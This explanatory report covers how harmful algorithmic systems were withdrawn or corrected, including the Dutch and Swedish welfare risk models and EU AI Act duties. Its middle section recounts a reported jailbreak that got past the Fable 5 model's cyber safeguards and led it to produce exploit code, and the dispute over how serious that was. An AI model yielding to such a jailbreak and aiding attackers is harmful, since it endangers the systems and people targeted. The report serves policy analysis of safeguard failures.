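The model selected nearly 93,000 claims from about 80,000 people, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's own study of what happened to them. About 67,000 of the claims were for housing benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. Without knowing how officials reached their decisions, we cannot tell from this figure whether the model was good at finding errors or whether it ruined tens of thousands of people.

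Until the end of 2019 the office applied the law strictly. An official could stop a parent's childcare benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) describes this rule, which could turn a small mistake into a large debt. The office also lost documents that parents had sent.

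The benefits office's study includes a sample of 100 childcare benefits that officials stopped after the model selected them. Officials sent 92 letters asking for information and received no complete answer to 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases, although the law required a reminder and a further wait before stopping the benefit. Many of these "errors" may therefore have been missing paperwork from people entitled to the money.

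The study mainly examined whether officials had treated the model's selections more harshly than other claims. It compared 1,200 claims selected by the model with 1,200 that the office had chosen for checks in other ways, such as by looking for large benefit amounts. In the childcare sample, the state later recognised 146 of 500 people selected by the model as victims of the benefits scandal, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. Officials phoned the model's selections somewhat more often. They also more often marked them for special treatment (233 of 600, against 186 of 600), which sent any later claim straight to a manual check.

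This is fairly good evidence that once a check had begun, it mattered little how the office had chosen the claim. It is weaker evidence that the model did no harm. The researchers took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from each group, so they could not find out whether the model's selections were stopped more often. The office had also singled out the comparison group as risky. To measure the effect of being selected, the researchers would have needed similar people whom nobody had checked. The comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. The office was also studying its own conduct, though two outside professors validated the design and results.

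The number of checks depended on how many staff were available, so without the model the office would probably have checked about as many people, under the same strict rules. The model mainly changed who was checked. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the ministry's 2022 letter, reports that 86 per cent of all recipients had a partner, compared with 23 per cent of those selected. The selected group also received far more in social assistance. A few months without benefit does more damage to a single parent with no savings than to a couple with two salaries, so the model may have increased the total harm even if it made no individual check harsher.

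The official inquiries held institutions responsible for most of the damage. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and a government advisory committee later found that the office had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee also criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found three violations, and only one concerned the model. The other two were keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities on file and using nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021.

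The 2024 parliamentary inquiry was more critical of the model itself. It found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since a biased method can select the people who are then treated harshly.

They do affect the choice of corrective action. Rollback or retraining would have changed which families received the letters. Sending reminders, continuing payments during the check and reclaiming only the amount overpaid would have protected everyone the office checked, however they were selected. An operator that looks only at the model will overlook these remedies.

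### The Swedish model and the 2024 analysis

Sweden's temporary parental benefit compensates parents who miss work to care for a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency's model scored applicants, and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. The agency has refused to disclose the model's inputs. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that people with the highest scores went to investigators who look for deliberate fraud, and that payments could be delayed during the investigation.

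The journalists obtained their data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. In 2018 the inspectorate had concluded that the model did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency rejected this. The inspectorate later released the data behind its conclusion, which covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017 and recorded whether investigators had found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of these people, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

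Lighthouse Reports used the random cases to estimate, for each group, how many of the 977,730 applicants had made mistakes. It then estimated how often the model selected people who had made none. The table shows its main results as ratios, so a figure of 2 means twice as high as in the comparison group.

| Group and comparison group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people without mistakes | Share of selected people who had made mistakes |
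|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence of unfairness is strongest for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them 1.5 times as often. Among the people it selected, women had made mistakes slightly less often than men. This counts against an argument the agency could make, that the model selected more women because more of the riskiest claims came from them. If that were so, the selected women should have made mistakes at least as often as the selected men.

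For the other three groups, the results in the last column are favourable to the agency. For example, investigators were more likely to find a mistake when the model selected someone with a foreign background than when it selected someone with a Swedish background. This will reassure people who judge a model by how often its selections are right. However, innocent people with a foreign background were investigated 2.4 times as often as innocent people with a Swedish background, and the group's share of selections was larger than its share of all mistakes. When groups differ in how often they make mistakes, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both how often its selections are right and how often innocent people are investigated, so someone has to decide which matters more.

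The data are from 2017 and do not allow researchers to combine characteristics, for example to study women with a foreign background. If about a fifth of applicants make mistakes, a random sample of this size could miss a difference of up to about 5 percentage points between women and men.

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that its models were more accurate than random selection and that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But a human also made every final decision in the Netherlands. The Swedish agency had also told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that people entitled to benefits would receive them whether or not the model flagged them. But a parent who cannot pay the rent while waiting for the money is at a disadvantage even if it eventually arrives.

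Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the journalists' methods, called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. The agency kept using it for about eight more months. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article among its reasons. On 5 September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (IMY, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

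The agency therefore stopped the model on its own initiative, though under pressure. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency wanted to assess whether the model complied with the new European AI regulation, and that employers now sent it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. Because this data was a good fallback, the agency would lose little by stopping the model, so the break-even probability was low. It could have applied the same reasoning in 2018, although the employers' data may not have been available then.

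### Why the model's own results cannot show its bias

A welfare office learns whether a claim contains a mistake only if someone checks it. If the model selects which claims staff check, the office can't find mistakes in the claims it doesn't select. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

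An invented example shows how misleading the records can be. Groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, and 10 per cent of the claims in each group contain a mistake. The model selects 1,000 people from A and 200 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 200 |
| Mistakes found | 300 | 60 |
| Mistakes that nobody finds | 700 | 940 |
| People without mistakes who are checked | 700 of 9,000 (7.8%) | 140 of 9,000 (1.6%) |

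The two groups make mistakes equally often, but innocent people in A are five times as likely to be checked. The office can't tell, because it sees only the first two rows. In both groups, 30 per cent of the checked claims contain mistakes, so the model seems equally accurate for both. The office has also found five times as many mistakes in A, which seems to justify checking A five times as often.

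The records would look the same if only 2 per cent of the claims in B contained mistakes. The model would then have found 60 of B's 200 mistakes, and its focus on A would be much easier to defend. No analysis of the first two rows can tell the two situations apart. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when nothing relevant is missing from the data.

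The office can solve this problem by also checking 500 randomly chosen claims from each group, whatever their scores. It should find about 50 mistakes in A. In B it should find about 50 if the groups are equally careful, but only about 10 if B makes mistakes in 2 per cent of claims. Chance would rarely move the larger figure by more than 13 or the smaller one by more than 6, so the office can tell which is true. It can also estimate how many mistakes the model misses in each group by multiplying the sample's mistake rate by the size of the group and subtracting the mistakes already found.

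Sweden's 1,047 random cases made up about a sixth of the data, and nobody could have calculated the table of disparities without them. The Dutch office also checked some random claims over the years, and retrained its model on those and the claims the model had selected. Retraining on a model's own selections can preserve its errors, as with the sepsis alerts, but here it may also have corrected one. The ministry explained that the citizenship indicator lost weight as officials found more and more correct claims from non-citizens. This kind of correction works only for people the model selects. If the model scores a group too low, nobody checks that group's claims and the error persists, unless officials also check a random sample.

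Random checks subject people to scrutiny without any reason to suspect them. The office can reduce this burden by continuing to pay them during the check. The reliability of the results also depends on the definition of a mistake. In a random sample of Swedish applications, 20.2 per cent had at least one wrongly paid day. The agency labelled every application with two or more such days as fraud, without investigating whether the parents had acted on purpose. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud, but with a cut-off of four days, just over 6 per cent would have.

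### What remains after a model is switched off

Switching off a model prevents new selections but does not restore benefits that officials have already stopped. Each of those decisions stays in force, along with any debt it created, until the office revises it or a court overturns it. Claimants usually have to start that process themselves, and few did. The nearly 93,000 Dutch selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

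In the study's childcare sample, the office accepted 46 of 67 objections and requests for revision from people selected by the model. With so many accepted, the lack of an objection is poor evidence that a decision was right. The two-thirds rate can't be applied to all the decisions, though, because people with strong cases are more likely to object.

In a 2022 letter, the Ministerie van Financiën reported that the office had also added the scores to fraud investigations and to inquiries related to the financing of terrorism. An outside review in 2023 found that this wider use had not directly led the office to correct or stop benefits. The office also kept the marks for special treatment, and later deleted those more than a year old.

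In Sweden, IMY closed its inquiry because the data processing it had planned to examine had ended. Closing the inquiry makes sense if the aim is to prevent future harm, but it left parents whom the model had wrongly selected since 2013 without an answer on whether the benefits agency had acted lawfully.

### Choosing which decisions to reopen

The Dutch office cannot identify the claims that were selected because of the score or an unlawful part of it, so it cannot follow the obvious rule of reopening only those cases. The indicators and their weights changed so often that nobody can reconstruct the selections. The ministry's analysis suggests that removing a single characteristic would seldom have changed the result, because selected people typically stood out on many indicators. That is plausible for claims with very high scores. But the office took only as many claims as its staff could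 handle, so every month some claims scored just high enough to be selected, and citizenship could have determined whether those were included.

Suppose the model selected 300 of 10,000 non-citizens and would have selected only 200 of them without the citizenship indicator. The indicator then caused 100 of the selections, but nobody knows which ones, so the probability that it caused any given person's selection is one in three. A review body that requires a probability above one half will reject all 300 complaints, although it knows that 100 are valid.

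It can avoid this problem by asking whether the official's decision was right, which does not depend on the score. Reviewers can check whether the office sent a reminder, lost a document or reclaimed far more than it had overpaid. To decide where to begin, they can review a random sample of old decisions of each type. Let *q* be the share of those decisions that were wrong, *L* the average loss to a claimant from a wrong one and *C* the cost of reviewing a case. Reopening every decision of that type is worthwhile when

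*qL* > *C*.

If 40 per cent of decisions to stop a benefit were wrong and each cost the claimant €8,000, the expected loss is €3,200 per case, which easily justifies a €1,000 review. If 5 per cent of the people whose benefit stayed the same suffered a wrongful delay that cost them €200, the expected loss is only €10. For them it would be enough to publicise the problem and review the cases of those who come forward. (These figures are invented, and a state may owe people a correction even when it costs more than they lost.)

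The Dutch recovery organisation also reopened cases in groups. Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Bijlage herbeoordelingen CAF door Commissie van Wijzen* (2020) assesses whether other fraud investigations, many of them aimed at childcare providers, were comparable to CAF 11, an investigation in which the state had already accepted that it had wronged parents. Reviewing cases in groups is quicker than proving bias in every file, but it can overlook people whom the model selected individually, outside any larger investigation.

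Reviewing individual cases was slow. At the end of 2020 the government promised €30,000 to every parent identified as a victim by an initial, lighter test, whatever the size of their loss. Parents with larger losses could ask for more, and the state also cancelled or took over many of their debts. The expected cost of the whole operation rose from about €500 million to more than €5 billion. With a flat payment, parents don't have to prove exactly what they lost, but every mistaken acceptance is expensive and more people have a reason to apply.

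By January 2024 the recovery organisation had recognised about 5,500 of the 80,000 people selected by the model as victims. Paying each victim the flat €30,000 would cost €165 million. Paying all 80,000 would cost €2.4 billion, and some of that money would go to people whose benefit had been raised by officials. The scheme compensates parents for how officials treated them, including how they were treated after the model selected them. When Dienst Toeslagen published its study in December 2024, the government had not decided whether to compensate people for the selection itself.

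## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, three days after its release in response to a US government order. The government feared the model might help attackers, but nobody has publicly shown that it injured anyone. By contrast, the Dutch benefits office ran its risk model for more than six years, and many of the people it selected lost money.

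### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

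Researchers at Amazon then reported a *jailbreak*, a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US Commerce Department export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users from both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

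On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an added filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reported that access was global again.

### The government's reasons

At first the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later described the letter's two legal grounds. One is a law on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China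 and Russia.

Mayer Brown also cites press reports that a US company had warned senior officials about the jailbreak, which supposedly gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities. If it did, the danger was real, because only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A jailbreak that defeated all of them would have given the public access to something close to Mythos 5.

The administration said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A credible source makes it more likely that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not really dispute. The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak unlocked.

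CNAS adds that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic mentions no request to do either in its public statement, although it says the government had given it verbal evidence, so the two sides had evidently talked. The order is easier to defend if the government had first asked for a fix and not got one.

Just Security also reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. There is no public evidence that this influenced the order. But the Commerce Department could have addressed the suspicion by explaining what the threat was and whether other companies' models posed the same threat.

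### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it got around the safeguards only in specific circumstances. The company said the software flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Testers had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

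Anthropic also objected to the threshold. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them "would essentially halt all new model deployments". An example with invented numbers supports this. Suppose officials thought at launch that there was a 5 per cent chance of a serious hole in the safeguards. Suppose also that researchers would find a narrow jailbreak within days in 90 per cent of models with a serious hole and in 60 per cent of models without one. After the discovery, the probability of a serious hole is

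(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.07.

A government that considers 7 per cent too dangerous would probably also have objected to 5 per cent. It should have done so before the launch, and could have, since it had helped to test the safeguards. This reasoning fails if the Amazon researchers found something broader than Anthropic believed.

Anthropic's description warrants some caution. On 12 June the company mentioned only minor flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic may have learned this only after reviewing the evidence more closely, but the episode shows why a government would not want to rely on a developer's first assessment.

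On 26 June, CNAS called the severity of the jailbreak "contested", and the models' return did not settle the question. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to lift the restrictions to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. This could mean that the new filter had reduced the risk or that officials had decided it was smaller than they first thought. According to Anthropic's summary, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but that assessment concerns the safeguards as a whole.

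### The argument from other models

Anthropic's most important claim was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. This claim applies the fallback question to attackers. The additional harm that a system makes possible, compared with the available alternatives, is often called its *marginal risk*. Suppose attackers could do 10 units of harm a day with a jailbroken Fable 5 and 9.5 with other models. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then prevent only 0.5 units a day. If the model provides 1 unit of benefit a day to everyone else, withdrawing it does more harm than good, even if the jailbreak certainly works.

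Anthropic ran tests after the order and reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, and keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would achieve little if a Chinese model can do the same work.

But the tests covered only what was in the Amazon report. To show that withdrawal would prevent little harm, Anthropic would also have to show that the jailbreak did not work on harder tasks, where the underlying model is better than other models. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of these stronger abilities. The best test would be to try the jailbreak on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't.

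The alternatives would also have to be about as easy to use, and work as well on a large scale. If Fable 5 finds a flaw in half of its attempts and another model finds it in one attempt out of 50, both "can" find it, but an attacker who checks 1,000 programs with such flaws, once each, would find about 500 flaws with Fable 5 and 20 with the other model. Speed and price matter too, as does the number of false leads, because an attacker needs more skill to sort good results from bad ones. Anthropic published no success rates or costs for the models it compared.

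Some differences support Anthropic's position. The company keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to detect misuse, so a careful attacker might prefer a model with less monitoring. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in a July test while those of two rival models did not. It argues that overall safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards. That argument applies only to tasks that model can do.

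Anthropic had a strong interest in the argument because its customers were losing access to its newest product. It also chose which models to test, and five of the eight were its own. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that Anthropic, after months of warning that its models were unusually powerful, now had to argue that other models could do the same. Both claims can be true if the jailbreak gave access only to ordinary abilities, but that was in dispute.

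Every developer could also make this argument by citing the others' models, and then no model would ever be restricted. If eight models share a dangerous ability, a government can reasonably conclude that it should restrict all eight. The argument therefore supports the claim that withdrawing one model is pointless much better than it supports the claim that the ability is safe.

The legal test, as Mayer Brown describes it, is whether there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will get the product. It does not obviously require the government to consider how much they would gain from it. So the order may have met the legal threshold and still have prevented very little harm.

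### Cutting off everyone

The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. Cutting off Americans made the directive more disruptive without making it any better at stopping foreign attackers.

For example, suppose American users and foreign users each get a total of 1 unit of benefit a day from the model, and a serious jailbreak would let foreign attackers do 10 units of harm. Barring only foreign users loses 1 unit of benefit, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the jailbreak is serious is above 1/10. Barring everyone loses 2 units and prevents the same harm, so the probability would have to be above 2/10.

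A ban by nationality would also have let some attackers through, because a foreign intelligence officer can lie about their nationality or use an American's account. If Anthropic had only asked users where they were from, it would have kept out honest foreigners but few spies. A total cut-off at least avoids this problem.

The second letter is an example of a more precise restriction. It restored Mythos 5 to organisations the government already trusted, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use it, so access depended less on nationality and more on trust in the organisation. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on a list of trusted organisations before launch, those organisations might not have lost access for two weeks. The original ban on Anthropic's foreign staff may also have slowed the investigation, because some of the people who knew the model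 best could not legally use it.

Anthropic could also have restricted Fable 5 by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until it had repaired the safeguard, while keeping Fable 5 available for other tasks, such as essays and spreadsheets. This would have been less certain to work, because the jailbreak had already got past the filter that recognises such requests. CNAS lists several milder responses than cutting off the public, including repairing the specific jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to people with verified identities.

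### What the withdrawal and the filter cost

Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an estimate of the losses caused by the suspension. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that probably counts everyone with access rather than everyone who used it in those three days. Most of them lost little, because they could go back to Opus 4.8 and had hardly had time to rely on the new model.

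Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their systems probably lost more. Some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure regained access in late June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones, when Fable 5 returned. If Mythos 5 is as good at finding flaws as Anthropic claims, an order meant to improve security delayed the repair of some flaws.

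The order also made customers less sure they could rely on American models. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had previously treated remote access to software as outside export controls, and warns that the new interpretation could affect many other cloud products. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the suspension prompted wider discussion of open models and of countries' control over their own AI.

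Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figures for this increase. Even before the withdrawal, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* had judged Fable's filters almost certainly stricter than any other leading model's. When a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, so they usually get a weaker answer rather than none.

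Even a small rise in false alarms can affect many people. If 100 of 10 million coding requests use the jailbreak, a filter that catches 99 of them but wrongly blocks an extra 0.1 per cent of the rest will block about 10,000 more harmless requests. Anthropic later retrained its separate biology filter to allow more harmless requests, so it may be able to reduce these false alarms too.

The filter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument. If the jailbreak allowed only routine defensive work that other models do freely, blocking it protects almost nobody. Anthropic may have wanted a wider safety margin around the dangerous abilities, or may have accepted the filter to get its models back. Either way, the filter made the models somewhat less useful to users in order to fix a problem that was, by the company's account, minor.

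### Four criteria for severity

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, so they could not establish what they disagreed about. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, in a framework it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
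| Breadth of the gain | Works for one narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

In an early draft, Anthropic adds up the scores to place the jailbreak in one of five bands, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each several times more serious than the last. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak goes in the lowest band.

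Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same result would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This rule almost decides the dispute over the Amazon report. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is only informational, however easy it is to use. The company has thus built its own defence into the first criterion, so someone other than the developer should measure the gain. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, and CNAS's separate proposal also considers whether the abilities are available elsewhere. CNAS recommends that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards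 and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. One of its four criteria, which Anthropic's lack, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

The industry has partly adopted Anthropic's criteria. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released Version 1.0 of a framework that uses almost the same four criteria (Kumari, *Explained*). Its criteria are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum described this as an initial version and asked for comments by 21 December.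 The framework is meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and does not bind a government that is deciding whether to order a model's withdrawal.

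## What the law requires when cause is only likely

When the US order against Fable 5 took effect, the public knew neither the government's evidence nor the standard it had applied. The European Union has written its standards into the AI Act, which imposes duties according to how dangerous a use of AI is. Several of these duties begin before anyone has proved that a system caused harm.

### Reporting under Article 73

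Article 73 of the Act covers *high-risk* systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and welfare, or built into certain regulated products. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

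According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause, and within 10 days. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for widespread infringements, which are breaches that harm people's collective interests in several EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first if it lacks information.

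The Act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable likelihood". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, comes close to setting one, but its wording is muddled. It treats an incident as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have occurred or would have been "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". The quoted phrase combines two different standards. A 30 per cent chance that a system caused an injury could well count as a reasonable likelihood, but it falls short of "more probable than not".

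The 15-day limit is also slightly circular. It runs from the day the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, but an incident is serious only if it led to harm. A provider that knows about an injury but doubts that its system caused it could argue that the 15 days have not begun. The better reading is that they have, because the limit applies "in any event". EU law on medical devices avoids this problem by requiring manufacturers to report on time even if they are unsure whether they have to. The AI Act has no such rule, but a provider in doubt loses little by sending an incomplete report.

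### The medical image and the refused loan

The draft guidance gives examples of indirect cause. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the analysis and misdiagnoses the patient, and the patient is harmed. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and a lender refuses them a loan because of the score. A human makes the final decision in both, but the system still counts as a cause. The Swedish benefits agency argued that an investigator always made the decision, but that defence would probably fail under this test.

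Under the draft, the provider is responsible for harm from misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, but not for harm from unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. US vehicle regulators took a similar approach when they treated Autopilot drivers' inattention as a consequence of the car's design.

Neither example would necessarily lead to a report under Article 73. Software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, and for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries go through the separate reporting system for devices. Under the draft, breaches of fundamental rights must be reported only if they significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". A scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but one mistaken loan refusal probably would not.

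Article 73 would apply to few of the systems in the earlier cases, even if all of them had operated in Europe. Hospital alerts and surgical navigation would mostly fall under medical device rules, and the draft leaves cars to their own legislation. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, though the provider of its underlying model may have separate duties. Welfare scoring is the system most likely to be covered.

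The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 and then published the guidance as an unfinished draft, in which several lists end in an ellipsis. It took comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins wrote in *European Commission publishes draft guidance* that it expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page still had only the draft at the end of May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

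### When the duty begins to bind

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But in July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed much of the chapter on high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the postponed parts apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

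The postponed parts include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. This suggests that Article 73, although already formally in force, covers no systems until those dates. This is an inference from the Act's structure, since the amendments do not mention Article 73's start date.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act will cover a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining a model to remove a fault might count as a significant change and bring the system under the Act, while adding a filter probably would not. An operator could therefore avoid the new duties by leaving the model alone, even if retraining would protect people better. Systems used by public authorities, such as welfare scoring, have a separate deadline.

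### The duty to act

Reporting an incident does not change the system, and the Act has other triggers for that. The table gives the main ones.

| Who must act | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately |
| Provider (Article 20) | Awareness that the system presents a risk | Investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities |
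| Deployer, the organisation using the system (Article 26) | Reason to consider that using it as instructed may make it present a risk | Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities |
| National authority (Article 79) | Sufficient reason to consider that the system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaks the rules, order correction, withdrawal or recall |

None of these triggers requires an injury or proof of cause. As in EU product law, "risk" here means a potential to harm people beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. US standards for vehicle and medical-device recalls also concern danger rather than past harm.

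Under the European Commission's *Article 20* text, the provider's strongest duty is to correct or remove a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act's rules, such as those on accuracy, data quality or human oversight. If a system follows all the rules but people still suspect that it hurts its users, the provider only has to investigate and inform the authorities. A system with inadequate record-keeping must be corrected even if it has never hurt anyone.

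An authority has more time. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, which shows the text before the July amendments, the authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to comply within 15 working days at most. If the operator does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system. Article 82 covers some cases that Article 20 does not, because it lets an authority demand measures against a system that follows the rules but still presents a risk.

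Deployers face the lowest threshold and have the least choice. A hospital using a high-risk system must suspend it once it has reason to think that normal use *may* make the system present a risk. Article 26 does not require the hospital to consider whether the fallback is worse. To keep using the system on those grounds, the hospital would have to argue that the system's smaller risk is "reasonable and acceptable" and so does not trigger the duty to suspend. That reading is sensible, but a cautious lawyer might not rely on it.

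### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

A rollback can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The literal wording covers only investigations, so it would not apply to a rollback meant purely to protect users. But the European Commission interprets it more broadly in its draft, which lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the relevant alterations and so would often cover a rollback.

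The conflict is limited because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. It can send a short notice, copy the system and roll back within the hour. This is easier when the product runs on the operator's own computers, because the operator can direct users to the old version and leave the suspect one intact but idle. In a car or a surgical device, an update may overwrite the version that was running during the accident, so someone has to copy that version first.

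The operator should save at least four things:

- *The model version.* This means the weights themselves, with a digital fingerprint that proves nobody has changed them since. A product name is not enough, because companies often update a model without renaming it.
- *The settings.* These include the standing instructions, filters, tools, stored memory and any documents that the system looked up. The same weights can give a different answer if one of these changes.
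- *The logs.* Investigators need the inputs, outputs, times and version for each interaction, along with any warnings the filters raised and what the staff did about them.
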